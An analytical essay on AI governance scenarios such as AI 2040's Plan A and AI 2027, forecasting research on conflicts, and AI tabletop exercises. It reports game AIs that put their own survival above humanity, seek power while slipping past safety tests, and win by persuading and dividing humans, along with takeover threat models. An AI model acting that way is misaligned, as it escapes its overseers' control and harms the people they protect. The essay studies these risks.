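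China is much the same actor in Plans A and C. It doesn't trust the United States, and it wants to check that any deal is being kept. The talks succeed in one plan and fail in the other because the American government is willing to let Chinese inspectors into its datacenters in only one of them. The happier ending didn't require a friendlier Beijing, which is a point in favor of the method. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the American government, the one actor exempted from the method.

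Lifland says he is very unsure of the precise estimates. Taken at face value, they explain why the group recommends a plan it considers unlikely. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by 4.7 points (0.1 × (72 − 25)), which is a large gain if human survival is at stake.

The authors are also sympathetic to Plan S and say it might be better than Plan A. Their objection is again about the actors, since they expect governments to abandon a halt within a decade or so. Alexander cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed, the race would restart with little progress on alignment, because researchers would have had only the old AIs to study.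 Plan A is supposed to make progress before the signatories lose interest.

### Would China sign, and would it cheat?

Alexander says the team spent more time on China's agreement than on almost anything else. Their main argument is that China is losing, so an enforced tie would suit it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, questions whether Beijing would see things this way. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A rising and confident power might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat that it doesn't expect. A co-author of the scenario conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but added that the United States would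 then have more reason to want a deal. Plan A already assumes that the United States is willing, however, so a closer race would mainly weaken China's reason to agree, which the team had promised to portray realistically.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a related objection from a commentator called Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with America but not a deal that enshrines American superiority. Plan A has elements of both. The two countries raise the ceiling on AI's abilities at the same rate, but according to Hamamoto, the United States gets 35% of computing power and robots, China gets 20%, and everyone else gets 45%. Mowshowitz agrees that terms acceptable to both sides would be hard to find, but adds that many agreements looked impossible until they were signed.

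If China did sign, it could still hide some chips, and the scenario assumes that it does. Alexander says 1.5% of existing chips escape the count, while Hamamoto reports about 1% from the scenario itself. In the scenario's calculations, a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and this is used as one of the deadlines for finishing the alignment work. Designing a treaty around the worst plausible cheating is good scenario scrutiny, because the plan no longer depends on anyone's good faith.

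The scenario's argument that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile is less complete. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario as saying that a covert project isn't worth trying because it has a less than 10% chance of victory. The reader replies that China wins either way, because the treaty slows America down. But China gets that benefit by signing, whether or not it cheats, so its decision to cheat depends on what cheating adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project has an 8% chance of winning, a 40% chance of being caught and a 52% chance of achieving nothing. Cheating is then worthwhile if victory is worth more than five times what China would lose by getting caught (0.4 ÷ 0.08). If the chance of being caught were 80%, victory would have to be worth more than ten times that loss. A low chance of victory therefore doesn't show that cheating is a bad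 bet unless the author also says how likely discovery is and how much China would lose from it.

The scenario deters open withdrawal from the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction." China builds new datacenters in Canada and America builds them in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's military. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them to prevent this. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia, so whoever walked out would lose its own machines. But Canada and Mongolia have interests too. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't see Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese datacenters, especially if their country was chosen as a soft target.

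The critic on LessWrong objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The president and Xi threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The critic asks why either government would put its economy at the mercy of its chief rival. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument can detect that an AI project has become too dangerous, so each side would worry that the other might use the threat of destruction for unrelated reasons. China might also come to depend less on AI chips than America does, and then gain by destroying everyone's chips.

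The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thought the deal was a significant improvement on having none. This addresses whether the world would be better off with the deal, but the critic was asking the equilibrium question of whether two governments would sign it.

Counting chips couldn't prevent somebody from discovering how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. To reduce that danger, Plan A steers progress towards bigger datacenters and away from better algorithms, because a datacenter can be switched off but a leaked algorithm can't be recalled. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter wanted to go further by restricting advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances. Another pointed out that both governments would then have any such discovery, and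 either could use it in secret. The deal would survive only if each government feared the technology enough to leave it alone unilaterally, which is a stronger assumption than fearing it enough to sign.

### *Selective Optimism*

The group paid Richard Ngo, a part-time consultant, to criticize its drafts. He published his remaining objections alongside the launch in *Selective Optimism*, an essay Mowshowitz attributes to him. Ngo warns readers that the payment means he isn't fully unbiased, but the group didn't review what he wrote.

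Ngo's first complaint is that *AI 2040* is an "optimistic forecast" rather than a forecast or a recommendation. It leaves out both events judged implausible and events judged undesirable, so readers can't tell why any given event is included. For instance, humanity hands control to AIs in 2040, only two years after alignment becomes a mature science. Ngo would want a far slower handover, and he can't tell whether this date is meant to be ideal or merely the best that politics would allow. He suggested removing every date after the deal. Similarly, the critic on LessWrong can't tell whether the Consortium's repeated wise decisions are a prediction or a hope.

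Hamamoto reports that the authors do separate recommendation from prediction. They recommend carrying out Plan A and predict what its effects would be. Larsen also pointed Ngo to a supplement that sorts the realistic parts from the aspirational ones. The text itself sometimes makes the distinction clear. By 2032 in the scenario, every American adult receives $45,000 a year from AI revenue, while people elsewhere average $1,200. The authors call this a concession to political reality, not what they consider fair. Labeling each major decision this way would answer much of Ngo's complaint, because readers could see which actor the authors thought they couldn't persuade.

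Ngo also thinks the authors inferred the race with China from the abstract idea that two rival powers would race for a decisive technology. He expects AI to disrupt both countries long before superintelligence and make their leaders cautious. In the United States, Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them as social media did, and Democrats fear the power of people like Elon Musk. China's leaders care a great deal about stability and controlling their population. Ngo argues that during the Cold War, domestic conflicts mattered more than the rivalry, and the United States raced hardest in the space program. This argument is weaker, because one of his examples of a domestic conflict is the Vietnam War, which the United States fought because of the rivalry. Both superpowers also built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

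Ngo's most original charge is that assuming a race helps to cause one. He compares the authors to John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who favored a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Some of the evidence that he favored an attack is second-hand, including what his wife and daughter believed. Von Neumann reasoned his way to what he thought was the equilibrium, but many practical frictions kept the two countries from ever reaching it. Ngo suggests that if enough influential people had believed von Neumann, they might have caused the war.

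Whether a belief can do this depends on the payoffs. In the first table in this report, each side does better by racing whatever it expects of the other, so no scenario could change its choice. In the second version, where racing alone was worth only 2, the best choice depends on what each side expects. Let q be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing is then worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, and racing is worth 2, so slowing is better when q is above one half. A popular story that lowered a careful government's estimate of q from 60% to 40% would lead it to race, and the rival, seeing this, would race too. Ngo's argument requires the world to resemble the second version, which it would if leaders are frightened of AI's effects at home, as he claims they will be.

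The US Air Force's mistake about Soviet missiles fits his argument better than von Neumann does, since believing that a rival is far ahead is a reason to build faster. There is also evidence that people with something to gain have spread the idea of an AI race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". None of this shows that a scenario about a race has changed what any government did. *AI 2040* is also an odd target for the charge, since it describes the race in order to argue for ending it.

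Larsen's answer, as Mowshowitz reports it, is that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, so a plan has to start there. That is a good reason to design a treaty that works between enemies. If the two governments turned out to trust each other more than expected, they would have wasted some money on inspectors, but a treaty that relied on trust could fail disastrously if they trusted each other less. Ngo agrees that a verified treaty may be needed eventually, but he wants it to grow out of regulation that each country has already adopted for its own reasons. He thinks such a treaty would be sturdier, and that a deal imposed from the top could become a way to consolidate power at home.

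The group has since moved closer to his view. Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 the group suggested starting with domestic regulation and extending it abroad later. Kokotajlo took the same position in the interview with Rodriguez, because he thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies slows China too. If he is right, the assumption that keeps America racing in Plan D, that China would take the lead if America slowed down, is partly wrong. A careful American government would then have less to lose by regulating first.

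Kokotajlo replied to Ngo that he was sympathetic to the criticisms in general, but not to the last one, that *AI 2027* was too uncritical about a sudden takeoff. Ngo had argued that AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test scores. Kokotajlo answered that he had been making public predictions since 2021 and had erred in both directions. He had overestimated AI-powered persuasion, but AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also counts faster AI research inside companies as a real effect, and probably the most important one. The disagreement bears on what governments want. Ngo expects control over AI to matter about as much in 10 to 20 years as control of the American or Chinese military does today. A government would have time to wait and see if it expected this, but not if it expected a rival to become unbeatable within a year.

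### A president who takes over the companies

A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed that Plan A never has the US government take over the AI companies. The political motives would be strong, because the public dislikes the companies, the candidates in the story keep trying out more dramatic ideas, and the simplest promise wins such a contest. The reader thinks the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in an emergency, would provide the legal authority. The reader also doubts that a government could believe in superintelligence strongly enough to make a deal with China and still leave it under private control.

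A takeover occurs only in Plan B, where the president controls a single merged project and uses it against China. No plan combines a takeover with a deal. To see whether that omission matters, one can replace the companies in Plan A with a state project and check which events would still happen.

If a president owned the American AI companies, Plan A's slowdown would still work. Inspectors can count chips and check datacenters regardless of who owns them, and fewer owners would make this easier. A deal can also cover private companies, since international inspectors already visit privately owned plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the part of the plan meant to prevent dictatorship would fail, because it relies on many companies watching one another's research and competing for customers, and the president would have removed most of the competition at home.

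A president would gain most from seizing an AI company in 2029, when doing so would bring the most advanced AI in the world. Once research is public and dozens of companies have caught up, a seizure would bring few secrets. The danger is therefore greatest in 2029, the year of the negotiations, when the president also has the strongest popular mandate to do something about AI. The scenario rules out a seizure at that point only by stipulation.

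A commenter on the LessWrong critique thinks this problem affects every such plan except a full halt, because the people carrying out any plan that avoids concentrating power would always prefer an otherwise identical plan in which they keep the power. The reply in the thread was that there are degrees of concentration, and that a consortium with several real democracies in it is far better than a single dictator. That is correct, but it leaves open what would stop the consortium's members from each becoming less democratic. Plan A's safeguard is that everyone can see what values the companies train into their AIs, which would make it hard to give one a secret loyalty. This would help less against a president who took control openly with voters' support.

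## Experiments on predicting what people and organisations will do

Scenario scrutiny works only if authors can tell what each actor would do next. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested how well people can predict this in real conflicts, and found that people working alone did little better than guessing.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with the case of Contact Energy, a private electricity company that wanted to know how its new competitors would behave after the New Zealand government split up the state generator. Its executives played the rival managers in simulated electricity trading. They ignored the result because it was so unlike what they expected of the market, but a manager later told Green that the game had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

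### Eight conflicts and five ways to predict them

For each conflict, Green gave forecasters a short description that stopped before the outcome and asked them to pick the decision that was actually made from a list of three to six. Random choices would have been right 28% of the time on average.

Some students made forecasts using only their judgment. Green also emailed 558 people, most of them members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 sent back forecasts, knowing that he would publish their names. Other students each received one role, put on a name badge and negotiated with students playing the other roles, usually for up to an hour. The group's decision became its forecast. Green calls this method simulated interaction.

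In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had chosen to study. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) gave the same eight conflicts to specialists in conflict, forecasting or the relevant field. The table combines the two studies and shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

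| Conflict | Chance | Students alone | Experts alone | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
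| Steel company's managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over river water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 62 |

The last column comes from 105 role-plays and the game theorists' column from 101 forecasts. Role-players were more accurate than game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by luck about once in 256 times if the methods were equally good. The role-players' most common forecast was right in seven of the eight conflicts, and the game theorists' in three. By contrast, when Green surveyed 77 academics, students and practitioners, their median guesses of accuracy were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-playing novices.

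More experienced conflict specialists were not more accurate. Those with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time. Experts were not more accurate when they felt confident, either. According to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, experts got 28% of their 68 high-confidence forecasts right and 41% of their 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts that gap could be chance, but a scenario author shouldn't treat a feeling of certainty as evidence that a forecast is right.

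Experts did better when they followed a procedure. Green (2004), in *Structured analogies in forecasting*, asked them to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, and 60% when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had personal experience of the closest one. Nobody has personal experience of a committee deciding whether to shut down a superhuman AI, though a former AI company employee may have experience of a dispute over publishing safety results.

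### Imagining the other person's position

Strategists often advise people to consider their opponent's point of view. Green and Armstrong tested this advice in *Role Thinking* (2011), using nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think about how each party would see the situation before forecasting its decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the others 33%, against 28% for chance. Groups who acted out the roles with each other were right 60% of the time.

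This finding bears most directly on scenario writing, because an author who asks what each actor could gain by doing something else is taking each actor's position in turn. Green and Armstrong suggest that conflicts are too complicated to work through this way, because the parties act and react many times and change as they do so. One person can imagine an opening offer and perhaps the reply, but by the fifth exchange is mostly guessing.

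Interaction between role-players can also reveal an outcome that forecasters would otherwise neglect. Armstrong studied a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher, John Wiley. Unaided judges gave a 12% chance that the talks would end in cancellation of the contract, while 42% of role-plays ended that way. The contract was cancelled. Most of the role-plays ended differently, but a negotiator who had seen them would have prepared for cancellation. In *Predicting the Outcome of Marketing Negotiations* (Armstrong and Hutcherson, 1989), 53% of predictions from role-playing were correct, compared with 7% from unaided opinion.

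The game theorists were the most accurate in only one case, the ninth in the 2002 study, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful product. Of their forecasts, 84% were right, against 76% of the role-plays and 34% of the unaided forecasts. Green left this case out of his later averages because the customers had no representative in the room, so there was nobody to negotiate with. He thinks the theorists may have done well because the board pursued its own interests, as their models assume.

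### Objections to the studies

The theorists may not have used much game theory. Green had five economics students rate the theorists' explanations from 0 to 10. The average rating was 2.6 for evidence that the theorists knew game theory and 2.2 for evidence that they had applied it. Forecasts with higher ratings for knowledge were right more often (48% against 33%), though the difference could be due to chance. Green concedes that he tested game theorists rather than formal models. His results therefore don't refute the models of AI races in the previous sections, but they suggest that knowing such models isn't enough to predict a particular company's decision.

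Armstrong was also closely involved in the research. He wrote four of the six original cases, and his own earlier experiments supplied many of the forecasts. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong 2002), he discloses that he promised Green publication in the *International Journal of Forecasting* before the reviewers reported, provided Green responded reasonably to their substantive concerns. He made the promise because he expected reviewers to reject findings that contradicted their beliefs. He called for a replication by someone who thought game theory might do better. Green's 2005 study added new conflicts, but Green chose and described them himself.

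Someone who describes a conflict after it has ended knows which details mattered, and may unintentionally give role-players a hint. The researchers listed the possible decisions before the conflict was over in only two cases, those of the nurses and the football players. In these two, role-players were right 71% of the time on average and game theorists 40%. In the other six, the figures were 59% and 28%. Role-players had an advantage of about 31 points in both groups, so it probably didn't come from the researchers knowing the outcome when they wrote the options, although two conflicts are very few.

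Deciding which forecasts were correct also took some judgment. Green first counted "either A or B" as a right answer in the supermarket case, then changed it to half right, which lowered the theorists' score from 31% to 23%. He also asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast. In three of the eight conflicts, most of them thought no option fully matched the real outcome. On these ratings, the role-plays averaged 6.6 out of 10, the theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the ranking stayed the same.

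According to a blog review, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), Gary Bolton raised a broader doubt, arguing that designing a role-play itself requires some game theory. Somebody has to decide who the parties are and what they can do. This is a serious point for AI scenarios, because choosing the parties is a large part of the problem. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that his commentators' concerns did not undermine the conclusion that people should prefer role-playing.

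The conflicts only partly resemble an AI race. Most involved two parties who knew each other, a single decision and a deadline. A race between AI companies lasts for years, the technology changes what the players want, and each company hides much of what it can do. The nearest matches are probably the takeover battle, whose outcome role-players predicted correctly 40% of the time, and the water dispute between two governments, where they were right 90% of the time. The steel company is a fair match for the internal arguments at OpenBrain, since its managers were competing with one another as well as deciding on an investment. Nobody knows whether role-playing would keep its advantage in a game with four companies, four AIs and two governments.

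### Why a detailed story feels more likely

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments on probability help to explain why scenarios can seem so convincing even though people predict decisions this badly. In their 1983 paper on what they called the conjunction fallacy, they described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

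Critics have replied that people may take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Another experiment in the same paper avoids the first problem by showing each group only one statement. The participants were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, mostly professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a cause more than tripled the average estimate, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

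The same thing can happen with a named company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that the leading AI company is short of cash in 2027. If it is, there is a 70% chance that it sells a model its evaluators consider dangerous, and if it isn't, the chance is 20%. The overall chance of a sale is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. The chance of the more detailed story, in which the company is short of cash and sells the model, is 28%. But someone reading that story learns about the shortage first, forgets that this motive was itself a guess, and judges the sale to be 70% likely. Green and Armstrong cite a related finding by Gettys, Kelly and Peterson that people judging a chain of events treat their best guess about each early step as if it were certain.

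Kahneman and Tversky described the simulation heuristic in 1982, using a story about two men who share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr. Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both men had expected to miss their flights, yet 96% of respondents thought Mr. Tees would be more upset, because it is easier to imagine him catching his.

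That experiment measured expected disappointment, but other psychologists found a similar effect on judgments of probability. John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American election, and they then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) had students imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, then thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms thought they were less likely to. A scenario author could similarly overrate a company run by a recognizable kind of ambitious chief executive and underrate a consortium or state project whose workings are hard to picture.

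### Language models as players

Language models could play all the parts in a role-play, which otherwise takes several people and an hour or more. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but they could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. This is a serious defect for scenario writing, because an author changes an actor's motives to see what else changes.

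Later experiments used stronger models. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the first payoff table above, between models from three companies. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. An author who used one of these models to play DeepCent would be adding its tendencies to the incentives the scenario specified. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly. Neither experiment had human players for comparison. The 2026 experiment on AI races described earlier did, and its models followed more extreme policies than people.

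So the models match the general direction of people's behaviour fairly closely, but not its variety or the particular moves people make, and a scenario depends on those moves. Green's eight conflicts would be a natural test of whether interaction between models improves forecasts, as interaction between students does, but the outcomes are public and may have been in the models' training data.

### What an author can conclude alone

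If a scenario depends on four decisions in which actors respond to one another, and its author is right about each as often as Green's game theorists were, the chance of getting all four right is 0.31^4, or about 1%. At the role-players' rate of 62%, it is about 15%. Both figures treat the four decisions as independent, and both are probably too high because scenario authors aren't given a short list that contains the right answer.

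The best reason to hope that AI scenarios predict better than the game theorists did is that more time goes into them. The game theorists spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, whereas *AI 2027* took many months to write and drew on close knowledge of the industry. Within Green's studies, people who took longer were no more accurate, but none of them took months. It is still risky to assume that the tenth draft of a negotiation is much closer to the truth than the first, since rewriting also makes the story easier to imagine.

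Working out an actor's choice at a desk is more defensible when the choice doesn't depend on anyone's reply. Whether the leading company puts AI research ahead of products, or keeps its best model in-house, is a bit like the drug company's decision, because self-interest may settle it. One case is weak evidence, but these events also seemed likely to happen even under a different leader. The vote on Agent-4, a treaty with China and a merger of the trailing companies all depend on how several parties respond to one another. For these, a scenario writer would do better to recruit a few people, give each a role and run the scene several times, as some groups now do in larger exercises for AI scenarios. If four runs in ten end in a walkout, the walkout deserves its own branch.

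The players will still need instructions. Green could interview people involved in some of the conflicts he studied and base the roles on what they told him. But for an AI company in 2028, the scenario's author has to write down what the chief executive wants, and if that is wrong, the players will act out the mistake.

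## Tabletop exercises and polls of AI company staff

In the ordinary disputes that Green studied, people predicted decisions better by role-playing than by thinking alone. AI tabletop exercises apply a similar method to companies, governments and AIs. About a dozen people take roles in a story like *AI 2027* and spend an afternoon bargaining and scheming, while a referee tells them the results of their moves. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 sessions of its own game to write *AI 2027*.

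### How a session runs

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the project has run its game more than 30 times. A session lasts four hours and has 8–14 players, who have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than the best humans and China has stolen the weights. The project chose this starting point because it is the last period in the scenario that it considers close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves. Because the sessions start by assuming that one American company leads, that China is close behind and that the company's security has failed, they can't be evidence for any of these.

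A newer version starts in January 2028. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement from Ω Labs, a community space in Montréal, lists the roles as the US government, the leading company's executives and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The referee, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested moves and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

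Dice also determine the AIs' goals. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes rolling badly when he played the AI. His character wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival above what was right for humanity. The game fixed how quickly the character became more capable, following *AI 2027*. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would have had better plans than his.

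Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s, has more formal rules. Players form four teams, usually of two or three people, representing the United States, China, an American technology company such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each turn stands for two years. A team chooses two "policy actions", which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of future technologies. Teams commit to their choices before seeing the others', and they can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then works out the results, using each team's scores for budget, soft power, military power and cyber power.

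"Radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the chart. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

### What happens again and again

The AI Futures Project describes the results of its tabletop exercises only loosely. Most sessions end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in only some of them. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few sessions escalate to a third world war.

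Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe in more detail 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of them ran the games, and the paper is based on their memories, supplemented by report forms they had filled in for 17 games. It mostly gives frequencies in words rather than numbers. The last column of the table lists features of the game that might make each event more common than it would be in reality.

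| Event | How often | Feature that may encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race each other | Almost always, when research is public | Research leads to talent, which speeds up research |
| Somebody champions AI safety | Almost every game | It can earn soft power |
| A team delays deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never | Teams have victory conditions, and the game ends |
| Several teams reach the most advanced AI on the final turn | Often | A turn lasts two years |
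| Governments race each other directly | A large minority of games | Governments need the companies' research capacity |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Quite a few games | Players build up military and cyber power |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games | Computing power drives research |
| Countries agree to slow down or build AI jointly | A few games, often with defections | The facilitator privately asks each party whether it will cheat |

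Facilitators offered the choice to delay deployment in almost every game, and nobody took it. If players would delay in more than about 7% of games, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no delays in 40 independent games. But the rules give a team little reason to wait. Several teams often finish on the last turn, and a team that waited has no time after that to benefit. A real company that waited three months would still exist afterwards, and might still be in the lead.

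Players sometimes pause earlier, before AI reaches human level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often leads to better endings, although they consider such caution perhaps less realistic. A team that pauses at that stage loses some progress but not the game, which fits the idea that a leader will slow down when it gives up little by doing so.

People playing AI companies tend to promise safety publicly and spend much of their time persuading governments that it matters, while putting most of their research effort into more capable AI. Near the end, they rush to do the missing safety work and prefer that someone else pay for it. OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, deals with the White House in much the same way. This similarity gives some support to Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions, but many of the players had read the same arguments about AI races that influenced *AI 2027*.

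Governments in the games usually step in late. Their players respond to problems that the last generation of AI has caused, and when they take control, it is often near the end of the game. China usually absorbs its company, while the United States forms a partnership in which the company often keeps the decision about deployment. However, the facilitators make an American team that tries to nationalise a company pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress and court challenges. These assumptions about American politics are reasonable, but because of them, the rarity of American nationalisation in the games isn't independent evidence that it would be rare in reality. The facilitators also designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early.

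Intelligence Rising's two-year turns are too long to show whether there will be one clear leader. Several teams often finish together, which seems to conflict with the single leader in *AI 2027*, but a company with a nine-month lead can finish in the same turn as its rival, and the game then treats them as level. The AI Futures Project's game has turns of one to three months, which could show such a lead, but it starts with the lead already in place.

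The number of finishers matters because each team rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being safe. The chance of a good ending is then 70% if one team finishes and 34% (0.7^3) if three do. This rule makes a close race more dangerous even if nobody cuts corners. A scenario author might agree with that assumption, but it was built into the game rather than discovered by the players.

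### Which roles change the ending

In early versions of Intelligence Rising, the designers tried adding other teams, but those that neither did advanced AI research nor governed it had few useful moves and tended not to affect the outcome much. This supports keeping most of the world in the background, as *AI 2027* does.

It is less clear that the designers picked the right companies. They chose large firms, and included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups turned out to be developing the best products, but their game included start-ups only as external shocks. The people playing Microsoft therefore made decisions that in reality were largely OpenAI's, and OpenAI had different investors and far fewer resources.

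The American president often matters a great deal. Intelligence Rising holds an election every two turns. The facilitator decides it with a dice roll, adjusted for events such as unemployment or foreign interference. When the presidency passes from a Democrat to a Republican in the game, trust and agreements with other countries usually suffer, and the world tends to end up worse off. But players portray Republican presidents in very different ways, and even American players struggle to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

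Players in the games also portrayed China as steadier and more careful about safety than the United States. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, 7 in the United States, 7 in other countries (none in China), and 8 entirely online. The players came mostly from Europe and North America and were more comfortable playing Western actors. Their portrayal of China might be accurate, but it reflects Western views of the country.

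Organisers sometimes change one role on purpose, applying actor substitution to a live game. A participant has described two such variants of the AI Futures Project's game. In one, the American president was unusually competent and worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's leaders had these qualities instead, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, but the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, couldn't persuade even Brazil to support its counterproposal, and had nothing to offer an American government that was winning and didn't fear an AI takeover.

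This suggests that caution is more useful in the actor that is ahead, as several of the formal models also imply. But there was only one session of each variant, and the players' choices and dice rolls differed between them. Kokotajlo thought that China could have bargained more aggressively, and the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Even with 12 sessions of each variant, a gap of less than about 40 percentage points in how often humans won could easily be luck.

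The person playing the AIs can affect the outcome more than any government. In the second variant, the AI sought power within some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for outrageous behaviour. The AI was also very persuasive and exploited conflicts between humans. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. The referee's view on this can determine whether an AI is able to persuade a president in March, only once it is superintelligent, or never.

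### Are the stories in equilibrium?

The AI Futures Project argues in a footnote to its essay on scenario scrutiny that its game produces stories that are "roughly in equilibrium", because each participant follows the incentives and goals of an assigned role. This is plausible, since an author who writes every part can forget what one actor would want, while someone who has played China for three hours will probably notice when a proposed treaty is bad for China.

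Players who follow their incentives may still not reach an equilibrium, because they often learn too late what the others have done. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators list research theft between teams among the most common events, yet it often surprises the victims late in the game. Many would presumably have spent more on security had they known. In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes the same mistake by spending too little on securing Agent-2. A story can therefore be realistic because it is out of equilibrium.

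The second version of the payoff table in the first section shows how this happens. Both companies prefer to slow down if the other does and to race if the other races. Suppose players differ in how much they trust each other, and each independently has a 60% chance of deciding to slow. Both slow in 36% of sessions and both race in 16%. In the other 48%, one slows while the other races, and each then wishes it had done the opposite. Almost half the sessions are out of equilibrium, even though every player followed the role's incentives. Players can correct such mistakes if the game has more turns and their moves are reversible.

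Each actor in a tabletop exercise also needs someone to play it. Ω Labs' list of roles doesn't include a trailing American company, so nobody will propose that the trailing companies pool their chips unless the Reality player thinks of it. *AI 2027* also omits that move. Adding roles for two rival companies would test it better than running the same game ten more times.

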